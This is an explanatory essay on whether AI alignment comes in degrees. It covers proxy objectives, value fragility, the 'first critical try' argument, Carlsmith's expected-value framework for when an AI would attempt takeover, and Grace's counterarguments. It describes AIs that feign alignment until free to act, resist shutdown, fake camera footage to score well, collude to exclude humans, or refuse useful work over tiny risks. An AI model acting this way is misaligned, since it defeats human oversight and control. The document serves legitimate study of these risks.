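# Degrees of alignment between AI objectives and human interests

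## What is being aligned with what

AI alignment is the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want, or what is good for them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener urged people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really have. A perfect match between a system's objectives and human interests may be out of reach. Some people in the field think a system that serves people in most respects will mostly be good for them, while others think the remaining mismatch can cancel all the benefits.

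A simple invented case shows where gaps can open. A company runs a video service and would like its viewers to be satisfied. It has no direct way to measure satisfaction, so it measures viewing time, and its engineers train a ranking system to order the videos on each person's screen so that the person watches for as long as possible. The system does this perfectly: no other ordering would yield more minutes. One viewer used to watch a film in the evening and now watches short clips until two in the morning. She sleeps badly, her work suffers, and she tells a friend that she would rather have the old evenings back. Nothing has malfunctioned. (Researchers have also measured what real ranking systems do to their users.)

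A system's objective is whatever its makers built, trained or told it to achieve, which here is to maximise viewing time. Viewing time is also a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for something people want but cannot measure as easily. The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. An affected party is anyone who bears the consequences, including the viewer and the colleague who finishes her work and has never opened the app. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, also counts people who never use AI among the humans in question if it may affect them. The viewer's lost sleep is a side effect, a change to the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises.

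Viewing time differs from what the company wanted, which was satisfied customers. What the company wants also differs from what is good for the viewer, and closing one gap does not close the other. If the company sells advertising and never cared about satisfaction, the system serves the company perfectly and the viewer is no better off. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls the match between a system and its operator direct alignment. It uses social alignment for the wider problem, which includes the system's effects on larger groups and the harm it does to outsiders. Better engineering helps mainly with direct alignment. Social misalignment typically comes from conflicts between individual and group goals, which Korinek and Balwit propose to address through governance.

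*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) divides the parties more finely, into the AI agent, the user, the developer and society, and treats an assistant as misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. The advertising company's system favours the developer over the user. The list of misaligned systems also includes those that harm the user and benefit nobody. The company's system would be one of these if tired viewers cancelled their subscriptions and the company lost money too.

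So the question "is this system aligned?" can be answered only once someone names the two things to compare. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation between two things and that researchers disagree about what each one is. In one of their examples, which resembles the video service, a recommender that maximises clicks may work just as its designers wish while critics call it misaligned with social cohesion or truthfulness. The machine's side of the relation can be the outputs that engineers measure, the service as it operates among real people, or the goal that a trained system ends up pursuing, which may differ from the one its makers specified.

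### Possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI system could be aligned with: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, or values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel mostly considers one person and one system. The video service involves at least two people, the one who gives the instructions and the one who watches, and the system can serve one well and the other badly.

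The system matched its instructions completely, because the company told it to maximise viewing time and it did. The problem with aligning a system to instructions is that it may follow them too literally. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. The video system matched the company's intentions less well, at least if the company wanted satisfied customers and never meant to keep anyone up until two. But a system that understood intentions perfectly would still carry out misinformed or malicious ones.

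The viewer keeps watching, so her revealed preference is for clips over sleep, and the system is satisfying it. Gabriel replies that people often choose what harms them, because they are addicted or ignorant or discount the future too heavily, and that deprived people may learn to want less. Many different sets of wants also fit the same behaviour, so the viewer may be staying up late because she loves the clips or because she can't stop. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that preferences can serve as proxies for people's values but should not be the target themselves.

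The preferences the viewer would have if she were rational and informed probably match her interests better, given what she told her friend. But someone would have to decide how to correct the preferences she actually shows, and a fully informed person can still have self-destructive goals, a point Gabriel takes from the philosopher David Hume.

A person's interests are what is good for her, regardless of what she says or does. Gabriel's examples include physical health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. The ranking system does badly by this standard because it shows the viewer clips she would rather not have watched, and watching them reduces her sleep and harms her work. The same system is therefore fully aligned with its principal's instructions and poorly aligned with the viewer's interests.

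Gabriel favours aligning AI with values rather than interests alone, in the form of fair principles that people with differing moral beliefs could endorse. A theft may serve the thief's interests without being permissible, and an account of interests does not settle how to trade one person's against another's, or whether those of future people and animals count. Interests are, however, the more natural measure of harm, because to harm someone is roughly to set back their interests. They are also less contested than most of the alternatives, since people who disagree about morality can usually agree that health and security matter. Gabriel treats avoiding damage to human interests as a rough boundary condition for acceptable AI, alongside safety.

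### Two definitions of a match

Deciding what an AI should be aligned with does not settle what counts as being aligned. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) starts from a verifier, a function that takes a whole sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is aligned with human interests and 0 if it is not. The paper then uses two numbers to allow for some tolerance.

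Delta (δ) is the maximum allowed probability of failure. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, can produce different sequences because the world is uncertain. The distribution of these sequences is δ-aligned if a sequence drawn from it at random passes the verifier with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.01, up to one run in a hundred may fail on average.

Epsilon (ε) allows for imperfect optimisation. Training seldom finds the best policy, so the definition covers every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. The objective is (ε, δ)-aligned if all of those policies are δ-aligned.

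A larger δ makes the test easier to pass, but a larger ε makes it harder because more policies have to be safe. Suppose the best policy yields 100 minutes of viewing a day and harms the viewer with probability 1%, while a rival policy yields 98 minutes and harms her with probability 10%. Set δ at 5%. If ε is 1 minute, only the 100-minute policy has to be safe, so the objective passes. If ε is 3 minutes, the 98-minute policy has to be safe too, so the objective fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues interpret the usual verbal accounts of alignment as setting both numbers at zero, so that every optimal policy must avoid catastrophe.

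The paper adds that most of the difficulty would go away if anyone could write the verifier as a program, because the designer could then subtract an enormous penalty from the reward whenever the verifier returned 0. In practice, people have an intuitive sense of what they would reject but cannot express it in code. They may also fail to notice what they ought to reject. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot trained to make people happy does so by gradually making them less intelligent, and a human observer might approve every step.

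The paper sets out this definition but rejects it as too broad. Driverless cars that perform exactly as designed might put professional drivers out of work and lead to social unrest. The verifier would then return 0, although many machines that don't use AI can have the same effect. The paper would instead limit the alignment problem to cases where the system changes the world as part of optimising its reward. It classes the binge viewing that followed Netflix's improved recommendations as a later by-product, without deciding whether binge viewing is bad. This may be a sensible way to divide up engineering work, but it leaves out a good part of the subject for someone asking about harm. The broad definition is better for that purpose, because the viewer loses sleep whether or not the binge viewing is a by-product.

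*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes two agents as aligned to the degree that their rankings of possible outcomes overlap. An agent whose only desire is to see a person's desires satisfied is maximally aligned with that person, though it may still fail them if it has a false belief or lacks the means. The paper leaves open how to measure overlap. It also doesn't settle whether the human ranking that matters is based on preferences, well-being or something else, which is the question Gabriel raises.

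One simple way to measure overlap is to count pairs. Take four ways the viewer's next few months could go, listed from best to worst for her:

- A: a film most evenings, which she enjoys
- B: no viewing at all
- C: clips until midnight, and some tiredness
- D: clips until morning, and the loss of her job

Four outcomes make six pairs, and an objective agrees with her interests on a pair when both rank the same outcome higher. Ranking by viewing time gives D, C, A, B, which agrees with her interests only in placing A above B. The table adds two other objectives the company might have used.

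| Objective | Ranking, highest first | Pairs that agree | Result if all four are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | D, C, A, B | 1 of 6 | D |
| Viewing time plus a large bonus for films she rates highly | A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | A |
| Predicted satisfaction, mistaking all-night viewing for delight | D, A, B, C | 3 of 6 | D |

The film bonus and the satisfaction predictor overlap equally with the viewer's interests, yet one gives her the best outcome and the other gives her the worst. This happens because the count weighs every place in the ranking equally, whereas a system that can bring about any of the four outcomes will bring about the one its objective ranks highest. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The viewer would lose some pleasant evenings if A and B were swapped, but she would lose a job if C and D were swapped. Researchers have proposed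 finer measures of the distance between objectives.

A verifier that rejects only D would correctly pass the film bonus and fail the other two objectives, given what each would do. It would also treat A, B and C as equally good. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim of avoiding unsafe outcomes from a maximalist aim of matching the best account of human values. A verifier suits the minimalist aim, but anyone who cares about the difference between A and C needs something like a ranking.

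The film bonus is unsafe if the catalogue runs out of films the viewer likes, because A is then no longer possible and the next item on the list is D. This is partial alignment, meaning that the objective matches human interests in some respects or situations but not in others. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes full alignment from practical alignment, which holds only relative to a set of inputs. A service that relied on the bonus would have to predict or control its inputs, in this case by keeping up the supply of films.

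### Three questions about degree

People who argue over whether alignment is a matter of degree may be asking whether the match between an AI's objective and human interests comes in degrees, whether the resulting harm does, or whether there is a level of match below which the outcome is disastrous.

The match can come in degrees, as the pair counts show, but a better match does not necessarily mean less harm. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) write about robots that keep learning after their designers release them. They object to simply maximising alignment because this policy assumes that closer alignment makes behaviour more acceptable, while a very closely aligned robot might still learn to do something that people find unacceptable. Großmann goes further, arguing that if alignment means fidelity to a target that someone fixed in advance, an aligned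 system can still cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

Accepting that match and harm come in degrees does not settle whether there is a threshold. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no, but adds that partial alignment is still likely to end in catastrophe. The book is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Someone more hopeful could agree that alignment has degrees but expect a small mismatch to do small damage, which people would then repair. The dispute is partly over whether an almost-right objective is like a key cut almost to the right pattern, which usually fails to open the lock, or like a cake with almost the right amount of sugar, which is still a cake. The answer may also depend on what the system can do. For example, a video service that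 shuts down at midnight cannot bring about D, however highly its objective ranks D.

Arguments about disaster need some common scale of harm. The following one is coarse, and its examples are illustrations.

| Level | What it looks like | Can people recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | A wasted evening, or a wrong answer that someone catches | Yes, at little cost |
| Serious harm to individuals | A lost job, lasting illness, a death | Society can; the person sometimes cannot |
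| Large, reversible losses | A financial collapse, or a decline in health across a population | Yes, slowly and at great expense |
| Permanent loss of human influence | People survive but can no longer change how the world is run | No |
| Extinction | No people remain | No |

"Reversible" means that a society can still change course, even though any deaths before the change are permanent. The boundaries are also blurred, especially between large reversible losses and permanent ones, because people may not know at the time whether they can get back what they have given up. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* lists partial losses of control among the edge cases and does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AI systems as a loss of control. For measuring harm, however, whether people can later take the power back matters more than whether they consented at the start.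 A voluntary transfer that nobody can undo belongs in the fourth row if it leaves people without a say.

How many people a mismatch affects matters as well as how severely it affects each of them. Losing an hour of sleep is a nuisance for one viewer, but if a hundred million viewers lose an hour every night, public health declines, even though the objective and its mismatch with each person's interests are the same.

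## The case that partial alignment is not enough

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an essay called *Value is Fragile*. He argued that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it carry over human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. The essay gave its name to value fragility, the more general claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimisation.

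Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but are missing just one. One mind lacks boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another values the feelings people enjoy but doesn't need them to be about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. A third places no value on conscious experience and might make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this case is possible.

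He thinks more than one omission would be this harmful, though not every one. *In Praise of Boredom*, also from 2009, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would matter most, and adds that people might want to befriend aliens who had evolved just these three. He would welcome a strange future, even a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he expects that a future not shaped by human values would be dull.

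Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent system would not see endless repetition as pointless, because it would judge repetition by its own objective, which doesn't penalize it. Suppose a system has a million evenings to fill and ten thousand activities to choose from. It can try each activity once and spend the other 990,000 evenings on whichever scored highest. The system can explore sensibly in this way without sharing the human desire for novelty for its own sake.

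The examples also depend on how the parts of value combine. Suppose someone scores a future from 0 to 10 on each of novelty, contact with reality and conscious experience. A future with no novelty and full marks on the rest is worth 20 out of 30 if its value is the sum of the scores, but 0 out of 1,000 if its value is the product. Yudkowsky is in effect multiplying. A reader who thinks a wonderful experience is still wonderful on its millionth repetition is adding, and would see the loss of novelty as serious but think that most of the value remains.

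### The premises

The argument has five premises, two about the objective, two about the power of the optimiser and one about both.

1. **Objective:** Human value has several components, and a future that lacks certain ones is worth little, however much it has of the others.
2. **Objective:** The system's objective omits or distorts at least one of these essential components.
3. **Power:** The system can choose among a huge range of futures, and it brings about the one its objective ranks highest.
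4. **Power:** Nobody can correct the system, and nobody else has the means to supply what its objective omits.
5. **Both:** The future that the objective ranks highest, out of so many, does not contain the missing component by luck.

It follows that the future is worth little. The 2009 essay is mostly about the first and last premises. It largely assumes that the optimiser is powerful, since each of its imagined minds controls the whole future.

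Yudkowsky supports the fifth premise by arguing that valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them. Carlsmith reconstructs a more formal argument, in which a slightly wrong objective may correlate with the right one over a small range of options, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger range, where the correlation breaks down. For example, a video service that can only choose among a hundred films will probably serve its viewers well by picking the one they watch longest. If it could also generate any clip, send any notification and study each viewer's weaknesses, the longest viewing would probably come from compulsion. Carlsmith adds that the argument is incomplete without an account of when and why the correlation fails, which theorems on over-optimisation partly provide.

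### Where the threshold lies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, brought the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they grant that alignment need not be perfect for the long-term outcome to be excellent, and that designers who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they argue that a mostly good outcome does not follow from a "mostly aligned" AI.

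Their threshold therefore applies to outcomes, while alignment itself comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares can agree that a superintelligence whose objective matches nine-tenths of what matters to people is more aligned than one whose objective matches half. They would still expect both to lead to catastrophe, because they think outcomes become good only when the match is very nearly complete.

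*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the site, returns to the mind that lacks only a taste for novelty. This time it specifies that such a mind would be catastrophic once it had the technology to get exactly what it wanted and could cut people out of its decisions. It considers this unlikely, because engineers skilled enough to give an AI every human value except novelty could almost surely stop it from acting before they had finished. It takes more seriously the case of an AI with a few humanlike drives, perhaps something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature. Observers might call such an AI humane, but with enough power it might pursue its curiosity without being conscious, and conserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself.

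It is tempting to think of partial alignment as a budget, so that an AI that is 5% aligned spends 5% of its resources on what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this would take an objective that contained the whole of human values at a low weight. An objective that contains some humanlike parts at full weight is a different thing, and it may give no weight at all to people living well. (Whether an AI would care about people even slightly is a separate dispute.)

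The standard for a good enough outcome has changed since 2009, when *Value is Fragile* measured a future against how good it could have been. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could carry out some task that made the world safer. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. A future in which everyone on Earth lived the same pleasant day for ever would meet this survival standard but fail the 2009 one. On a scale of harm, it would count as a permanent loss of human influence rather than extinction.

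So the fragility argument predicts a worthless future, but it does not by itself predict that anyone dies. That prediction also requires the claim that the future the system most prefers has no people in it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim when they say that flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to the overwhelming majority of problems. An AI would keep such people around only if it cared specifically about having flourishing people.

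*AGI Ruin* describes two ways to get past the threshold. One is to build an AI whose goals exactly match what people would want on reflection, which could safely run everything without supervision. The other is to build a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or switch it off even though its values differ from theirs. Corrigibility would make the fourth premise false, because people could repair a flawed objective after seeing what it did and would not need a perfect one. Yudkowsky considers both approaches unworkable with current methods, though he thinks the second is less hopeless. Corrigibility is difficult because a system can seldom achieve its goal after someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

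Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an AI that does what people mean. Its designers would point it at humanity and whatever humanity is trying to do, rather than list every human value with the right weight. Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could build such an AI one day, but not by rushing, and not by training AIs without understanding what happens inside them.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from a premise close to Yudkowsky's, that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value people could achieve. It warns against concluding that such futures are very unlikely, since people might deliberately aim for them. Few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because designers aimed at flight. But aircraft designers could learn from crashes and try again, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the makers of superintelligence will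 not have that chance.

### The first system nobody can correct

The argument divides AI development into Before and After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After, it could do these things if it tried. Developers have to do their testing Before, since a serious enough failure After would leave nobody to learn from it. The alignment methods must therefore work in conditions where no one has tested them. Yudkowsky calls this getting alignment right on the "first critical try", and says most of the danger comes from having to do so.

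The conditions differ partly because the system has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who is thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. To see whether Bob abuses power, the town first makes him its mock dictator. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the test can't show what he will do when he commands an army. The example comes from the book's online resources, as quoted by a commenter on a review of the book.

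Researchers could try to test an AI by deceiving it into believing it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the value of this test depends on a theory of how the AI thinks, including whether its state in the laboratory resembles the one it would enter with real power. Nobody can fully check that theory until an AI has that power. If the AI has meanwhile designed a smarter successor, the theory must also cover a mind the researchers never studied.

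*AGI Ruin* adds a rough estimate of how many alignment problems will appear too late. A capable AI might deceive its programmers by looking more aligned than it is. If this problem is about average in how early it appears as systems become more capable, then around half of all the alignment problems of superintelligence appear after it, when an AI may already be hiding things. Researchers can try to produce the later problems early, in small experiments, but they first have to guess what the problems are, and a remedy that works in the experiment must still work in a far more capable system.

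Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to an AI behaving well 95% of the time, because it can do so without having 95% of the right values. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they compare a friendly-seeming AI to a program that predicts birds without becoming a bird.

Tests can't distinguish between two kinds of system that would do equally well on them. For example, suppose an engineer believes there is a 20% chance that a system cares about people in the right way, and an 80% chance that it has only learned to behave well in situations like its training. If both kinds of system would behave well in 95% of tests, a result of 95% leaves the chances at 20% and 80%, and ten thousand more tests of the same type wouldn't change them. The result is still evidence that the system doesn't misbehave at every opportunity.

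The calculation changes if the second kind of system behaves slightly worse than the first in testing. Suppose it would behave well in only 90% of tests and the results are independent. After 100 tests with 95 good results, the chance that the tested system cares about people in the right way rises from 20% to about 57%. After 200 tests with 190 good results, it is about 88%. How much we can learn from testing therefore depends heavily on whether a misaligned system can match an aligned one throughout.

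In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the alignment researcher Boaz Barak objects that the book treats a continuous process as binary. In the discussion below the review, he rewrites the story of Bob to include many Bobs, each more capable than the last, who work as interns, then as managers, then perhaps as real mayors. The disaster would be a surprise only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects people to see increasingly large failures first. He says people might explain these away and still end in disaster, but they would have had many chances to avoid it.

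Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, takes a similar position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but thinks people can learn something from experiments and failures before it. Yudkowsky also allows that weaker systems can provide "all sorts of information". They differ over how much of it will still apply. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that methods only have to carry over from each model to the next, so those used on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, don't need to work on GPT-5.4. One commenter replies that this relies on the AI doing nothing drastic before its makers have updated their defences.

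A commenter on Barak's review describes a case in which gradual progress would not help. Suppose that AIs above capability level X can reliably hide their intentions, and that AIs can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then catch and study misaligned AIs below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The AIs they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that are bad at hiding. If takeover became possible before reliable hiding did, researchers would have better evidence.

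The Before-and-After argument establishes that some untested step remains however smoothly AI improves, but not that the step is large. As another commenter remarks, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to think that gaining the power to take over is a bigger change than a move between countries, since it alters what a misaligned system stands to gain by misbehaving. Their confidence that current methods will fail at this step also depends on their judgement that researchers understand too little about the inside of these systems to predict what they will do.

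### Weaker optimisers and shared power

Neither argument depends on AI improving suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no confident view on whether progress will be fast, and the AI in their book's story is not far beyond human abilities when it begins to cause a catastrophe. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, also denies that its case depends on an AI rapidly redesigning itself. Both arguments require an AI that people cannot correct, but they differ in how strongly that AI has to optimise.

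| | It brings about whatever its objective ranks highest | It settles for familiar, good-enough options |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can correct it** | Both arguments apply in full | The fragility argument is weaker, but the first try still matters |
| **People can correct it and hold most of the power** | It may do great damage before someone steps in | Neither argument applies, and the damage varies from case to case |

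A system that settles for good-enough options mostly chooses ones that serve both its objective and people's interests, so leaving a component out of its objective may lose only part of the value. The fragility argument is much weaker for such a system. The Before-and-After argument is weakened less, because a dictator can do permanent harm without being an extreme optimiser if he prefers to keep power and nobody can remove him.

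The video service is in the bottom row. Its owners can change the objective and its viewers can leave, so even serious harm from it would not show that every imperfect objective leads to disaster. Carlsmith and the researcher Katja Grace have challenged the fragility argument even for the top row. Carlsmith asks whether it would condemn most humans too, and Grace notes how particular its examples are.

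People might decide to build only systems they can correct. Yudkowsky answers that if one developer stops at weak, safe systems, another will build a stronger one, and only an AI powerful enough to be dangerous could prevent that. His third and fourth premises are therefore partly predictions about competition between developers. An agreement that kept everyone from building dangerously powerful systems would make those premises false while it held, though he expects the necessary knowledge and computer chips to keep spreading unless progress in both stops worldwide.

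Power might also be divided among several AIs, so that no single flawed objective decides the future. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave humanity out. For example, if one AI designs a machine and another checks it for safety, the designer could commit to sharing its gains with any checker that approves the design. The checker would have to verify that commitment, which Yudkowsky says human-level minds could not do. If the AIs can't make such deals, or if some of them side with people, an AI that has no sense of boredom and controls a tenth of the world's resources might waste only that tenth, as long as the others can stop it from taking more.

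## The case that alignment tolerates errors

A flawed objective can ruin the whole future only if the system pursuing it gains control. Whether an AI would try to take over the world is therefore a separate question from whether it would do anything good with it, a distinction drawn by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Value fragility is directly relevant to what an AI would do with the world, but its relevance to whether the AI would attempt a takeover depends on how hard that would be.

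### Reasons to take over

In Carlsmith's framework, whether an AI attempts a takeover depends on its chance of success and on how it ranks the best outcome available without a takeover, the power it would gain, the steps it would have to take, and a failed attempt. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 points under its objective and a failed one is worth 0. If a world run by people is worth 99, the AI gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 99%. If that world is worth 10, a chance above 10% is enough. An AI averse to the necessary steps, such as lying or breaking the law, needs a higher chance of success.

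| Score of a world run by people | Chance of success needed, with no aversion | Chance needed, with an aversion worth 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Above 99% | It never gains by trying |
| 10 | Above 10% | Above 15% |

If takeover is so easy that the AI has a 99.9% chance of success, an AI with no aversion gains by trying in both rows. So the argument that an AI would attempt an easy takeover doesn't depend on value fragility. Carlsmith thinks it applies about equally to an AI whose long-term objective is exactly right, since people run the world imperfectly and the AI could do better. People might live very well under such an AI, but they could still lose their influence permanently.

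Value fragility matters more when takeover is hard, because it can also lower the score that a human-controlled future gets on the AI's objective. A future optimised for human values might contain almost nothing that a slightly different objective rewards, just as a world full of paperclips contains almost nothing people want. That could lower the score from 99 to 10 and make a risky takeover attempt worthwhile for the AI.

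The score might also stay high because an objective gets nearly all its value from a small amount of resources, so that the rest of the universe adds little, or because it covers only a short period. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk means existential risk), gives the example of someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game, and who therefore shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. People could also commit to giving AIs a share of the future, provided the AIs had reason to believe them.

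All of this helps less as AIs become more capable. Rating the human-run world highly deters an AI only while an attempt to take power might fail, and aversions deter it only while every route to power involves something it is averse to. An AI with very many routes will probably find one that involves none of those things.

### Rules and long-term goals

Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, accepts that a slightly wrong long-term objective leads to a nearly worthless world if a system optimises it hard enough. But he argues that people don't need to build such a system and can instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and reject any action that would involve seizing power or resisting shutdown. He thinks these AIs can be safe even if they have strange or flawed motives.

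Carlsmith's main analogy is with image recognition. A program may recognise cats in a way no human does and still label most new photographs correctly. Building a program whose highest-scoring image, out of all possible images, is a good picture of a cat is much harder, because the search for that image exploits every oddity in how the program works. He thinks rejecting dangerous actions is more like labelling photographs. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing to do. They may refuse to lie now even if this means they will tell five lies later.

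To test how exact such a rule has to be, Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs in some other cases. The AI might still refuse every lie that matters. Similarly, two people can disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched cases and both remain trustworthy in unusual real ones. To show that this kind of safety is fragile, someone would have to argue that slightly different rules that produce the same behaviour in training probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. Carlsmith has not seen such an argument, but nobody has shown that the rules are robust either, so the question remains open.

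The analogy is weakest where an AI combines rules with a demanding goal. Suppose an AI has to make as much money as possible over ten years and can choose among a thousand plans. A hundred of them would give it dangerous power, and its rules exclude 99 of those. If it picked at random from the 901 plans left, it would pick the dangerous one about 0.1% of the time. But if dangerous power is also the best way to make money, it will pick that plan every time. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Rules that filter plans can therefore come under heavy optimisation pressure even though nobody asked the AI to maximise anything about the rules.

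Carlsmith regards this as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is deciding how much weight to give the rules. If they have too little, a large enough gain will outweigh them, and if they have too much, the AI may refuse useful work because of a tiny risk of breaking one.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that its authors, Yudkowsky and Soares, proposed research on correctable AIs in 2014. They still doubt that anyone can build one with current methods. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, their colleague Max Harms goes further than Carlsmith by proposing an AI with no values of its own, only complete deference to its operators. Harms expects any preference beyond deference, even one that people share, to become distorted as the AI improves itself. If he is right, adding a good rule to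 an AI's long-term goal is not enough, and the goal itself has to be removed.

In addition to shaping an AI's motives, Carlsmith says developers can limit what it has access to, which puts dangerous plans out of reach and leaves its rules with fewer gaps to cover. He would have developers finish making an AI more capable while it has no route to power, test it at that level, and only then give it more freedom. This would make the untested step smaller, because the AI that gets new options would be the same one they had tested. It wouldn't help much if the AI had behaved well in order to mislead them. Carlsmith is very worried about that possibility, and although he thinks relying on alien motives in AIs smarter than people could work, he calls it extremely dangerous.

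### How close is close enough

Grace questions whether even a long-term objective has to be exactly right. People would probably still differ in their values after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went, so human values cover a range. A future shaped by an AI whose objective falls within that range may be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other human. Grace allows that such a future could still be a huge loss by one's own standards, but the problem would not be specific to AI. A wider range includes objectives that are not human, but incentives can keep AIs with those objectives from doing much harm, as they do with most malicious people. She expects this wider range to shrink as AIs become more capable.

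Training then has to produce an objective inside the region. Grace calls the distance between the trained objective and the intended one *d*, and expects it to be small and to shrink with more data. But she says *d* could be almost anything if the AI understands its situation and pretends to have the intended objective until it is free to act on its own.

Grace supports her optimism by comparing a mind that has every human value except boredom to a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but a program trained on many photographs almost never does, although Grace did once see a generated face made of neon green goo. She suspects that the fragility argument seemed more natural in 2009, when people expected to write human values down by hand.

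The comparison is good evidence that machine learning can capture something complicated that nobody knows how to write down, but weaker evidence about systems that have to outdo their examples. A face generator produces images like the ones it was shown, but nobody can show an AI examples of plans better than any human could devise. An obvious way to get such plans is to train a model to score plans, then search for the one it scores highest. When people do the same with faces, the highest-scoring image generally doesn't look like a face.

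The harm a small error does also depends on which plans it affects. Suppose an objective scores every possible plan within 1 point of its true value. At worst, it overrates the chosen plan by 1 point and underrates the best plan by 1 point, so the chosen plan is worth at most 2 points less than the best one. In general, if no score is off by more than ε, the loss is at most 2ε. Now suppose an objective scores 999 of 1,000 plans exactly right, the best of which is worth 90 points, but gives 100 points to the remaining plan, which is worth nothing. Its average error is only 0.1 points, but the system picks the worthless plan and loses 90 points.

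Errors of this second kind could easily arise if people reward an AI for results that look good to them. The objective would be accurate whenever people could see what was happening, but a plan that faked their camera footage would score highest. Grace says she can't describe a slight difference in objectives that would survive a lot of training and still be catastrophic. This difference is a candidate, although it is slight only in that it rarely matters.

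Yudkowsky's position has moved in this direction. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too poor to produce a near miss, such as a mind that lacks only one or two human values. He now expects objectives that are roughly right in situations like those in training, but whose highest-ranked outcome in other situations is far from what their designers hoped for. So Grace's reply works well against the 2009 examples but less well against his present view.

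### Aligned enough for what

An AI might do what a person wants because it shares the person's values or because the person pays it. Some people think payment would be enough. A paperclip maximiser could work for wages and spend them on paperclips, which would benefit both it and its employer. If AIs could own property and enforce contracts, the most capable would earn the most and would have little reason to risk everything on a violent takeover. They would also have a reason to uphold the law, because each generation of AIs will eventually become obsolete and would not want a precedent for robbing the obsolete. Humans would start out owning most of the capital and could live on the income.

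This shows that peaceful cooperation doesn't require shared values. Most people already deal with strangers this way. But it works only while the law is stronger than the parties cooperating. If AIs became able to change the rules together, the same objective that had made them want wages would make them want their employers' capital too, and they could protect obsolete AIs without protecting people. Even without any crime, people might own the economy on paper but find it harder every year to get what they want from it. A bargain between an AI and its employer also doesn't help those who are affected by it but have nothing to trade.

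Alignment also has to meet a lower standard if AIs only have to be good assistants. Some alignment researchers call an AI well aligned if it helps a person work faster and better without doing anything more dangerous than the person would have done alone. An AI that tried to carry out everything the person would want on reflection would be even better aligned. Researchers could use good assistants to help them work out how to build that AI, so they don't have to build it first.

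Carlsmith, who is similarly hopeful, thinks more capable AIs could do an enormous amount of safety research if they follow instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots. He also argues that anyone who treats an AI's strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should treat its ordinary good behaviour as evidence that alignment is easier than they thought.

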